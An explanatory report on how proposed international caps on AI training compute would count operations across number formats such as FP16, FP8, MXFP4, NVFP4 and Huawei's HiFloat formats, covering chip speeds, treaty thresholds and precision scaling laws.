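# Counting training operations across number formats in international caps on AI compute

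## What does a cap on training compute count, and what is a number format?

A cap on training compute limits how much arithmetic a developer may do to train an AI model. Drafts of international agreements state the limit as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation. Chips can do this arithmetic on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and this choice of number format, or precision, affects how fast they work. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that policy proposals often use as a reference, performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16 and about twice as many in the 8-bit format FP8.

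Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 29 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed. In FP16, the run uses 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap. In FP8, on the same chips for the same time and again at 40% of peak speed, it uses 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. Whether the second run contains twice as much training depends on how much an 8-bit operation contributes to a model compared with a 16-bit one. If the treaty specifies only "FLOP", it counts every operation equally by default.

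No international treaty capping AI training compute is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, so the rule for counting operations is still undecided.

### Operations, speed and matrix multiplication

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, which performs 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 A100s running at the same speed.

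Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and adds up the products to get each output. Each multiplication followed by an addition is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and counts as two operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows this convention because chipmakers' specification sheets usually do, and warns that some profiling software counts a MAC as one. An auditor who mixed the two conventions would be off by a factor of two, as large as the gap between FP16 and FP8.

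Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic. In the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, one layer turns 1,024 inputs into 4,096 outputs. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the matrix multiplication takes 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 operations, about 8.4 million. Adding a constant to each output and applying a simple nonlinear function takes another 8,192, about a thousandth as many. In practice, a rule about number formats therefore mainly concerns the format used for matrix multiplication.

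### How FP32, FP16, BF16 and INT8 store a number

A floating-point number has three fields. The sign bit marks it as positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds its digits. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m / 2^p)

where s is the sign bit, e and m are the exponent and mantissa read as whole numbers, and p is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that lets the exponent go negative: 15 when the exponent has five bits, 127 when it has eight.

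The number 0.1 equals 1.6 × 2^−4. FP16 stores the exponent −4 as 11, because the format adds 15 to the exponent. The ten-bit mantissa stores the fraction 0.6 as 0.6 × 1,024 = 614.4, rounded to 614. The stored value is therefore (1 + 614/1,024) / 16, or about 0.0999756. The same steps apply to the other formats, with fields of different widths, except for INT8, which has no exponent.

| Format | Sign / exponent / mantissa bits | 0.1 in bits | Value read back | Largest value |
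|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0 01111011 10011001100110011001101 | 0.1000000015 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0 01011 1001100110 | 0.0999756 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0 01111011 1001101 | 0.1000977 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| INT8 | 8-bit whole number | 00001101 (13, with a scale of 1/127) | 0.1023622 | 127 × scale |

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently. BF16 is FP32 with most of the mantissa cut off, so it keeps FP32's range but loses precision. Its error in storing 0.1 is four times FP16's. But one million is too large for FP16, while BF16 stores it as 999,424.

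An INT8 value is a whole number from −128 to 127. Software keeps a separate scale factor to convert it back into a fraction; the table assumes that the values to be stored run from −1 to 1. An operation on two INT8 numbers is not strictly a *floating-point* operation, so a cap that names only FLOP would not literally cover it. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem by writing "operations" throughout, and Epoch AI's widely cited database of training compute includes integer operations for older models that relied on them. The 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats shrink the exponent and mantissa further.

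### Mixed-precision training

Large training runs seldom use one format throughout. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, the set of changes to the parameters that would improve those predictions. In the recipe that Micikevicius and colleagues described in 2017, software keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32, rounds them to 16 bits for the matrix multiplications of both passes, and then applies the gradient to the FP32 copy.

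Developers keep the master copy because single updates are small. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 values lie about 0.0005 apart. If a training step calls for a change of 0.0001, a BF16 parameter rounds back to its old value, and a thousand such steps in the same direction would leave it unchanged. In FP32 they would move it from 0.1 to 0.2. FP16 has a second weakness, its narrow range, which turns any gradient value below roughly 3 × 10^−8 into zero. Developers work around this by multiplying the model's error by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same constant afterwards. BF16 rarely needs this workaround.

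*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, counts only the matrix multiplications and treats the FP32 work on individual elements as negligible. Under that approach, the mixture of formats in a run has little effect on the count. When a developer reports a "BF16 run", the label describes the format of the multiplications, not of everything the chips did.

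### Two ways to total a run

An architecture-based count starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one MAC, which is two operations. The backward pass takes two more MACs per parameter, one to pass the error back to the layer below and one to compute the parameter's gradient and add it to a running total. The three MACs make six operations. Updating the parameter takes a few more, but this happens only once per batch of many tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token.

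The formula leaves out the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it needs to count only the active parameters. It still gives a good estimate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one, a difference of about 6%.

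A hardware-based count starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%.

Only the hardware-based formula contains a term that depends on the number format, which is the chip's peak speed. OpenAI disclosed that it trained iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, for about 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip) but did not give the format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The V100's FP32 speed is about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, so the same chip-days in FP32 would have come to about an eighth as many FLOP. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,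 also had to assume a format to convert FLOP into chip time. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he calculated that 10^26 FLOP is about 150 million A100-hours, assuming BF16 because the A100 does not support FP8.

Done correctly, the two counts agree whatever the format. A developer who moves a given model from FP16 to FP8 doubles the peak speed and, at the same utilisation, halves the time. The product of chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation therefore stays the same, as does 6 × parameters × tokens, but each operation takes half as many chip-hours. An inspector who multiplies the chip-hours of an FP8 run by the FP16 peak speed will count only half the operations that took place. Where formats are mixed on the same chips and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format, which errs towards overstating the total.

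They nonetheless recommend the hardware-based count for regulators, because it is simple, works for any training method and does not force developers to reveal their architecture and data. That is a reasonable trade-off for a reporting rule with a margin of error. It is more awkward for a hard cap, because the hardware-based count, though easier to check from outside, requires knowing the number format.

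### Limits on a run and limits on a cluster

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes "FLOP caps", which limit total operations, from "hardware caps", which limit the capacity of the machines. Most of the published treaty proposals include both. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The monitoring rule supports the ban because, by MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice.

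The 730-day figure assumes FP16 and 100% utilisation. In FP8, the same 16 chips could do the same number of operations in 365 days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would take about five years in FP16 and two and a half in FP8, so the safeguard still works, but with half the margin. The draft partly accounts for this problem by defining an H100 either by its FP16 speed or by a US export-control rating that multiplies speed by bit length.

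The proposals differ far more in their thresholds than in their structure.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Oversight of runs above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | oversight above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

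The figures for Miotti and colleagues come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement measures. The survey also lists a fourth plan, which bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and sets no speed limit. Scher and colleagues have a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP but does not ban them.

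A limit on computing speed depends on the choice of number format at least as much as a limit on total operations does. In a footnote, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) translates its limit of 10^18 FLOP/s "very roughly" into 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure matches that chip's FP16 speed. At the B200's FP16 speed of around 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the limit would be about 400 chips, and 100 fits only with a lower-precision figure from the specification sheet. A company with 200 B200s would be over the limit if its chips were counted at the lower precision, but at about half the limit if they were counted at FP16. Aguirre wants a standards body to write a detailed technical standard for counting, which would have to settle questions like this.

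Once negotiators pick a cap, a factor-of-two ambiguity about number formats can determine whether a particular training run is legal. The same factor may matter less while they are choosing the cap, because the proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* also finds that even doubling a cap would have relatively little effect on how many past algorithmic advances it would have allowed.

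Some proposals for slowing AI don't need a FLOP total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable, for example at 15%. An auditor could in principle measure that share in chip-hours, without considering number formats.

### Why total compute stands in for capability

A cap on training compute is meant to limit what models can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the basic reason for not limiting capabilities directly: developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. They can estimate the number of operations in advance. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check this number without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost,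 so the burden falls on the richest developers.

Training compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as training compute rises. MIRI acknowledges that prediction error does not measure dangerous abilities and that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality. In practice, the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about a factor of three a year. That yearly change is larger than the gap between FP16 and FP8, and unlike the choice of format, it affects every developer's count alike.

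Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model. A change of number format could break this link between counted compute and capability. If FP8 operations train a model as well as BF16 operations do, a rule that counts each FP8 operation as half lets a developer do twice as much training under the same cap. If FP8 operations train it noticeably worse, a rule that counts every operation as one overstates the contribution of FP8 training relative to BF16.

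## Which low-precision formats do American and Chinese chips use?

Nvidia's current chips and Huawei's newest ones both run E4M3 and E5M2, the two layouts that people usually mean by "FP8". Both also run MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which a group of numbers shares one scaling factor. Nvidia also has its own format, NVFP4, and Huawei has two, HiFloat8 and HiFloat4. The Ascend 910C, an older Huawei chip still in production, has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

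### E4M3 and E5M2

The names E4M3 and E5M2 give the number of exponent and mantissa bits, and a sign bit brings each format to eight. E4M3 is more precise, while E5M2 covers a wider range. Both use the same formula as FP16, with an exponent bias of 7 for E4M3 and 15 for E5M2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for parameters and activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) and E5M2 for gradients, though some networks can train with only one format.

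Positive E5M2 values range from 2^−16 (about 0.000015) to 57,344, while positive E4M3 values range only from 2^−9 (about 0.002) to 448. E4M3 has no infinity, and it represents ordinary values with most of the bit patterns that formats usually reserve for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation. Its maximum would otherwise be 240.

Even for a format as simple as E4M3, implementations differ in how they handle numbers that are too large for it. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats with test values, records that some implementations store 1,000 as 448, the nearest value available, while others store it as NaN. The industry standard permits both.

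### Shared scales: MXFP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4

E4M3 would round a matrix of values near 0.0001 to zeros. Software prevents this by first dividing the numbers by a scale factor, as it does for INT8. FP8 systems differ in how many numbers share a factor. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes the options, the coarsest of which is one FP32 factor for a whole matrix. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model with one FP32 factor for each run of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 tile of parameters. The Microscaling (MX) standard, which several chip and software companies wrote together, uses one factor for every 32 numbers.

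An MX scale has eight exponent bits and no mantissa, a layout called E8M0, so it is always a power of two and a chip can apply it exactly by shifting exponents. *MX+* (2025) lists 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point MX formats and an 8-bit integer one, all with groups of 32 values.

*MXCode* (2026) gives a formula for what the shared scale costs:

bits per number = element bits + scale bits / group size

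For MXFP4 this is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25. The same formula applies to the other formats:

| Format | Element | Numbers per group | Shared scale | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 8.25 |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | 8-bit power of two | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | 8-bit E4M3 number | 4.5 |
| HiFloat4 | E1M2 | 64 | 32 bits in three levels | 4.5 |

The parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take up 203 GB at exactly 4 bits each and 228 GB in NVFP4 or HiFloat4.

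MXFP4 and NVFP4 both store numbers as E2M1 elements, which can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of elements shares a scale that converts these to the actual values. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, which makes them coarse. Suppose a group of 32 numbers has a largest value of 1.0 and also contains 0.1. MXFP4 can use a scale of 1/4, which stores 1.0 as 4. A scale of 1/8 would put it at 8, above the maximum of 6. With a scale of 1/4, 0.1 becomes 0.4, rounds to 0.5, and comes back as 0.125, an error of 25%.

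NVFP4's scale has mantissa bits, so it can map the group's largest value to 6, the top of the element range, or close to it. If 1.0 is the largest value in both the group and the whole matrix, the scale is effectively 1/6. Then 0.1 becomes 0.6, rounds to 0.5, and is decoded as 0.083, an error of 17%. NVFP4 also halves the group size, so an unusually large value reduces the precision of fewer neighbours. However, it uses a quarter of a bit more per number, and software normally adds an FP32 factor for the whole matrix because E4M3 scales have a narrow range.

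The same power-of-two scale does much less harm to MXFP8. It can leave the largest value in a group up to a factor of two below the format's maximum. Losing one power of two matters much less for E4M3, which covers about 18, than for E2M1, which covers fewer than four.

### HiFloat8

Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, began work on its own low-precision formats in 2021. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 8-bit result, HiFloat8 (HiF8). Luo and colleagues wanted a single format for both the forward and backward passes of training, in place of the E4M3 and E5M2 pair. The numbers of exponent and mantissa bits in HiF8 vary with the size of the value being stored.

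A HiF8 number has four fields: sign, dot, exponent and mantissa. The dot field is two to four bits long, and its pattern determines how many exponent bits follow. The mantissa takes the rest of the eight bits. Numbers near one need fewer exponent bits, so they have more bits for the mantissa.

| Power of two | Sizes covered | Dot field | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
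| 0 | 1 to 2 | 0001 | 0 | 3 | 5.9% |
| ±1 | 0.5 to 1; 2 to 4 | 001 | 1 | 3 | 5.9% |
| ±2 to ±3 | 0.125 to 0.5; 4 to 16 | 01 | 2 | 3 | 5.9% |
| ±4 to ±7 | 0.0078 to 0.125; 16 to 256 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 11% |
| ±8 to ±15 | 0.00003 to 0.0078; 256 to 32,768 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| −16 to −22 | 0.0000002 to 0.00003 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

In the last row, the three bits that would otherwise hold the mantissa select one of seven extra powers of two, which extends the format's range but leaves no bits for the mantissa.

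HiF8 encodes 0.1, or 1.6 × 2^−4, as 0 10 100 10. The first 0 marks the number as positive. Because the power is −4, the dot field is 10 and three exponent bits follow. The first exponent bit is 1 because the power is negative. The other two give the power's size, 4, which is 100 in binary. The leading 1 is the same for every nonzero power, so HiF8 leaves it out and stores 00. The last two bits hold the mantissa. The fraction 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, or 10 in binary. The code reads back as 1.5 × 2^−4 = 0.09375.

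To store 0.1, or 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, E4M3 adds 7 to the exponent, giving 3. It has three mantissa bits, so the fraction becomes 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which rounds to 5. The resulting code, 0 0011 101, decodes to 0.1015625. The error is 1.6%, compared with 6.3% for HiF8, which has one fewer mantissa bit at this size.

Other numbers give different winners. The values below have no scale factor applied:

| Number | E4M3 | E5M2 | HiF8 |
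|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 448 or NaN | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.35 | 0.34375 | 0.375 | 0.34375 |
| 0.1 | 0.1015625 | 0.09375 | 0.09375 |
| 0.001 | 0.00195 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000095 |

HiF8 is as precise as E4M3 between 0.125 and 16 and less precise in most of the rest of E4M3's range, but it covers a wider range than E4M3. Counting the extra powers at the bottom, HiF8 spans 38 powers of two, compared with 18 for E4M3, 32 for E5M2 and 40 for FP16. A developer using E4M3 can make up much of the difference with scale factors if the numbers that share a factor are similar in size.

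Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, that HiF8 has precision close to FP16's and efficiency comparable with FP8's. The comparison with FP16 is fair for range but not for precision, since FP16 has ten mantissa bits for all normal numbers and HiF8 has at most three.

### HiFloat4

HiFloat4 (HiF4) applies the idea of a shared scale at three levels. According to Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, a group contains 64 four-bit elements and 32 bits of scale data. The elements have evenly spaced sizes from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. Eight of the scale bits form a small floating-point number, in a layout called E6M2, that applies to the whole group. Another eight bits each cover eight neighbouring elements, and the last sixteen each cover four. Each of these single bits doubles the elements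 it covers when it is 1:

value = group scale × 2^(a + b) × element

where a is the bit shared by eight elements and b the bit shared by four.

The value that a HiF4 chip multiplies in place of 0.1 depends on the numbers next to it. In a group whose largest value is 1.0, the conversion divides 1.0 by 7, the largest value an element can reach with its doubling bits, and rounds the result to an available scale, 0.15625. Dividing 0.1 by this scale gives 0.64. If the 0.1 is surrounded by other small numbers, 0.64 rounds to 0.75, which converts back to 0.117, about as far off as in NVFP4. If the 0.1 is in the same set of four as 1.0, both of its doubling bits are set, so its steps are four times as wide and it converts back to 0.156.

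Luo and colleagues converted 18 large matrices of random numbers drawn from a bell curve to each format and compared the mean squared errors. NVFP4's error was 1.32 times HiF4's, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times HiF4's. These ratios held at every size tested, except where the numbers approached the limits of NVFP4's range and its error rose sharply. Adding a scaling factor for the whole matrix removed that problem. Luo and colleagues designed HiF4 and used synthetic data for the test, and they note that errors on real model values may differ.

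They also compare the chip area and power that the two formats need. Chips that do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed typically add up 64 products at a time. Those products fill one HiF4 group or four NVFP4 groups, each with its own scale to apply. By their estimate, HiF4 needs about a third of the extra chip area that NVFP4 does for this step, and about 10% less power.

Xu presented HiF4 mainly as a way to speed up inference, which means running finished models. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) applies it to training.

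### DeepSeek's "UE8M0 FP8"

When DeepSeek released its V3.1 model on 21 August 2025, it wrote that the model used "UE8M0 FP8 Scale for parameter precision". It added in a comment that the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips". Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* quotes both statements. Jiang pointed out in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency* that DeepSeek did not name a chipmaker.

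UE8M0 is the format of the scale factor, and the numbers being scaled remain ordinary FP8 values. The U stands for unsigned, and E8M0 is the power-of-two layout from the MX standard. DeepSeek's V3 model used an FP32 scale factor. Replacing it with an 8-bit power of two spares the chip a full floating-point multiplication each time it applies the scale. DeepSeek's two-sentence description does not specify how many numbers share each scale. If 32 do, the format is the same as MXFP8.

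The format also isn't exclusive to Chinese hardware. According to BestHub's *What Is UE8M0 FP8 and Why It's Boosting China's Next‑Gen AI Chips*, a thinly sourced explainer, DeepSeek's open-source library for FP8 matrix multiplication already supported UE8M0 on Nvidia chips. Four weeks after DeepSeek's post, Xu announced that Huawei's coming Ascend 950 would support MXFP8. HiF8 is a better candidate for a format that Chinese developers might train in and only Chinese chips can run.

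Jiang reported that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 in the format, but the part of the announcement that Geopolitechs quotes covers only the precision of the parameters. A company can release parameters in one format after training in another.

### Which chips run which formats

A chip runs a format natively if its circuits multiply numbers directly in that format. Nvidia has added native formats in almost every generation. Volta added FP16 matrix units in 2017, the A100's generation added BF16, the H100's added FP8, and Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300, added 6-bit and 4-bit formats. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, began to ship in 2026. Epoch AI treats Huawei as a useful proxy for Chinese chipmaking as a whole because Huawei is the country's leading AI chip designer.

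The table gives peak speeds per chip in quadrillions of operations per second (PFLOPS, or 10^15 FLOP/s).

| Chip | FP16 and BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | none | 2.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 (NVFP4, MXFP4) | 5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 (NVFP4, MXFP4) | 0.17 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 (NVFP4) | 0.25 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | none | none | yes |
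| Huawei Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 0.49 | 0.92 (also MXFP8, HiF8) | 1.78 (MXFP4) | 0.92 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, top grade | 0.55 | 1.03 (also MXFP8, HiF8) | 2.01 (MXFP4) | yes |

The Nvidia figures are "dense" speeds, but Nvidia often advertises "sparse" ones, which assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. Nvidia's specification for a rack of 72 B200-class chips lists 720 PFLOPS in FP8, or 10 per chip, and the dense speed is half that. For Rubin, the hardware news site Wccftech reproduces Nvidia's table, which lists 35 PFLOPS in NVFP4 for training and 50 for inference. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on AI hardware, marks the inference figure as sparse. An inspector who used the wrong line of a specification sheet could be off by a factor of two, in addition to any error from differences in number format.

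Halving the number of bits used to double the speed, and on the H100 and B200 it still does. On the B300, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as FP8. On Rubin, FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, and NVFP4 is 8.75 times as fast as BF16. Nvidia has nearly abandoned INT8, which on Rubin runs at about a seventieth of the speed of FP8, although both formats use eight bits. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in a presentation for Nvidia on Blackwell, list the same number of operations per clock cycle for FP6 as for FP8, although FP6 uses fewer bits.

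The Ascend 910C does not run FP8 natively. Tom's Hardware lists its formats as FP32, HF32 (a reduced-precision 32-bit format), FP16, BF16 and INT8, and Xu's keynote presents FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4 as additions in the 950 series. Xu gives a speed of up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 910Cs, or 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, which must be a 16-bit figure because the chip has no FP8 mode. Software on a 910C can store numbers in FP8 to save memory, but it has to convert them to another format before multiplying. If it converts them to BF16, a run that a developer describes as "FP8" takes as much chip time as a BF16 run.

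Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, made up of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. On those numbers, more than a quarter of Huawei's output this year will be 910Cs, which have no FP8 arithmetic. The 910B and 910C chips that it sold in earlier years also lack it.

Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die with different memory. The PR is for the early stage of inference and for recommendation systems, and the DT is for training and the later stage of inference. Both run FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 and MXFP4, but not HiF4, which Huawei plans to support on the Ascend 960. Lockwood reports that the 950 had entered commercial use by September 2026 and that Huawei had brought the training version of the 960 forward to the first quarter of 2027. According to Huawei's roadmap, the 960 will be twice as fast as the 950, at about 2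 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in 4-bit formats.

Huawei's headline figure for the 950, 1 PFLOPS in FP8, is for the top grade, which has 36 cores. The products on its website are slower. The *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists 58.8 PFLOPS in HiF8 for a cabinet of 64 950DTs, or 0.92 per chip. The *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* lists 6.43 PFLOPS for eight 950DTs, or 0.80 per chip. A hardware-based count that assumed the headline speed for the Atlas 650E would be about 24% too high.

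Huawei's published speeds for the 950 combine the chip's matrix units with its vector units, which handle work on individual elements. According to Lockwood, the matrix units run HiF8 and MXFP8 at exactly twice their FP16 speed and MXFP4 at four times, but adding the vector units lowers the published ratios to about 1.9 and 3.7. For the 32-core grade, the published figures fit a BF16 matrix speed of about 433 trillion operations per second plus a constant 53 trillion from the vector units. That gives 486 trillion in BF16, 919 trillion in HiF8 and 1,785 trillion in MXFP4, all within one trillion of the published totals. Training compute depends on the matrix units, so the published speeds overstate the relevant peak by about 12% in BF16 and 3% in MXFP4.

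### What "8-bit" and "4-bit" leave undefined

A rule that specifies only a bit count groups together formats that represent different sets of numbers. E4M3, E5M2, HiF8 and INT8 all use eight bits, but without a scale factor, HiF8 stores 0.000001 as a nonzero number while the others round it to zero. Format names can also be ambiguous. MXCode uses "MXFP4 formats" as a collective term for the standard MXFP4, NVFP4 and a variant with a wider-ranging scale, so a treaty annex that listed "MXFP4" could mean one format or all three.

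The number of bits also changes during the operation. In the usual FP8 recipe, the backward pass multiplies E4M3 numbers by E5M2 numbers, so the circuits need room for a sign bit, five exponent bits and three mantissa bits. Luo and colleagues note in the HiFloat8 paper that hardware designers call this nine-bit format FP9. Four-bit formats widen too. In the designs that the HiFloat4 paper compares, the chip converts HiF4 or NVFP4 elements to 5-bit integers before multiplying them, and the sum of 64 HiF4 products is a 17-bit number.

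The MX standard fixes how numbers are stored and what the exact answer would be, but it leaves the precision of the running total, the rounding and the order of the additions to each chipmaker, according to *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making MXFP4 training give identical results on different platforms. Two chips can therefore both perform a standard MXFP4 operation and return slightly different results.

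By convention, an operation's bit count is the width of the numbers being multiplied, so a BF16 operation counts as 16 bits even though the chip adds up the products in FP32. An NVFP4 multiplication could still count as 4 bits (the size of each element), 4.5 bits (the storage per element, including the shared scale) or 5 bits (the width at the multiplier). Relative to a 16-bit operation, these give weights of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.31. A developer allowed to count 4 bits instead of 5 could perform 25% more operations under the same cap.

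## How much model quality is lost when training uses fewer bits?

Training in FP8 barely reduces a model's quality. Training mostly in a 4-bit format reduces it somewhat more, and works only if the developer handles rounding carefully and, in long runs, keeps some layers in 16 bits. Researchers measure the reduction by training the same model twice on the same data, once in the low-precision format and once in BF16 (or sometimes FP8). Both runs do the same number of operations, so the difference between the two models reflects the format. Researchers usually compare the models' loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

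A small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute, because each further cut in loss takes more training than the last. Nvidia measured this directly in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) by training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in each of three formats. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 model, so closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36% more operations. A cap counts operations, so negotiators need to know this increase, but most papers report only the gap in loss.

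### A scaling law with bits in it

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, gave the first systematic answer. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is a floor that no amount of training removes. Kumar and colleagues found that training in fewer bits acts like training a smaller model. They replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

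effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

The three P's are the numbers of bits used for the parameters, the activations, and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Each γ is a fitted constant that reflects how sensitive the corresponding part is to rounding. With many bits, every bracket is close to 1 and the model keeps nearly all its parameters. With few bits, the brackets shrink, and multiplying them together compounds the loss.

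To fit the formula, they trained 465 small language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision of the three parts between 3 and 12 bits, separately and in combination, and trained BF16 models for comparison. They then checked the formula's predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows its predictions, using their fitted constants, for a model of 220 million parameters trained on 26 billion tokens.

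| Bits | Effective parameters | Predicted loss | Increase over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 3.198 | none |
| 8 | 83% | 3.227 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 3.592 | 12% |

Training at 8 bits raises the loss by less than 1%, but the model performs like one with a sixth fewer parameters. At 4 bits, it performs like a model about a fifth of its size.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which precision gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. They assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bits, as bit-length weighting does. Under that rule, a developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 can train twice as many parameters with the same compute, and 83% of that is about 1.7 times the original number. Moving to 4 bits allows four times as many parameters, but 19% of that is only about 0.8 times the original. The best precision under this rule is 7 to 8 bits. When they trained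 models with equal bit-weighted compute in formats from FP4 to FP32, the best results came close to that range.

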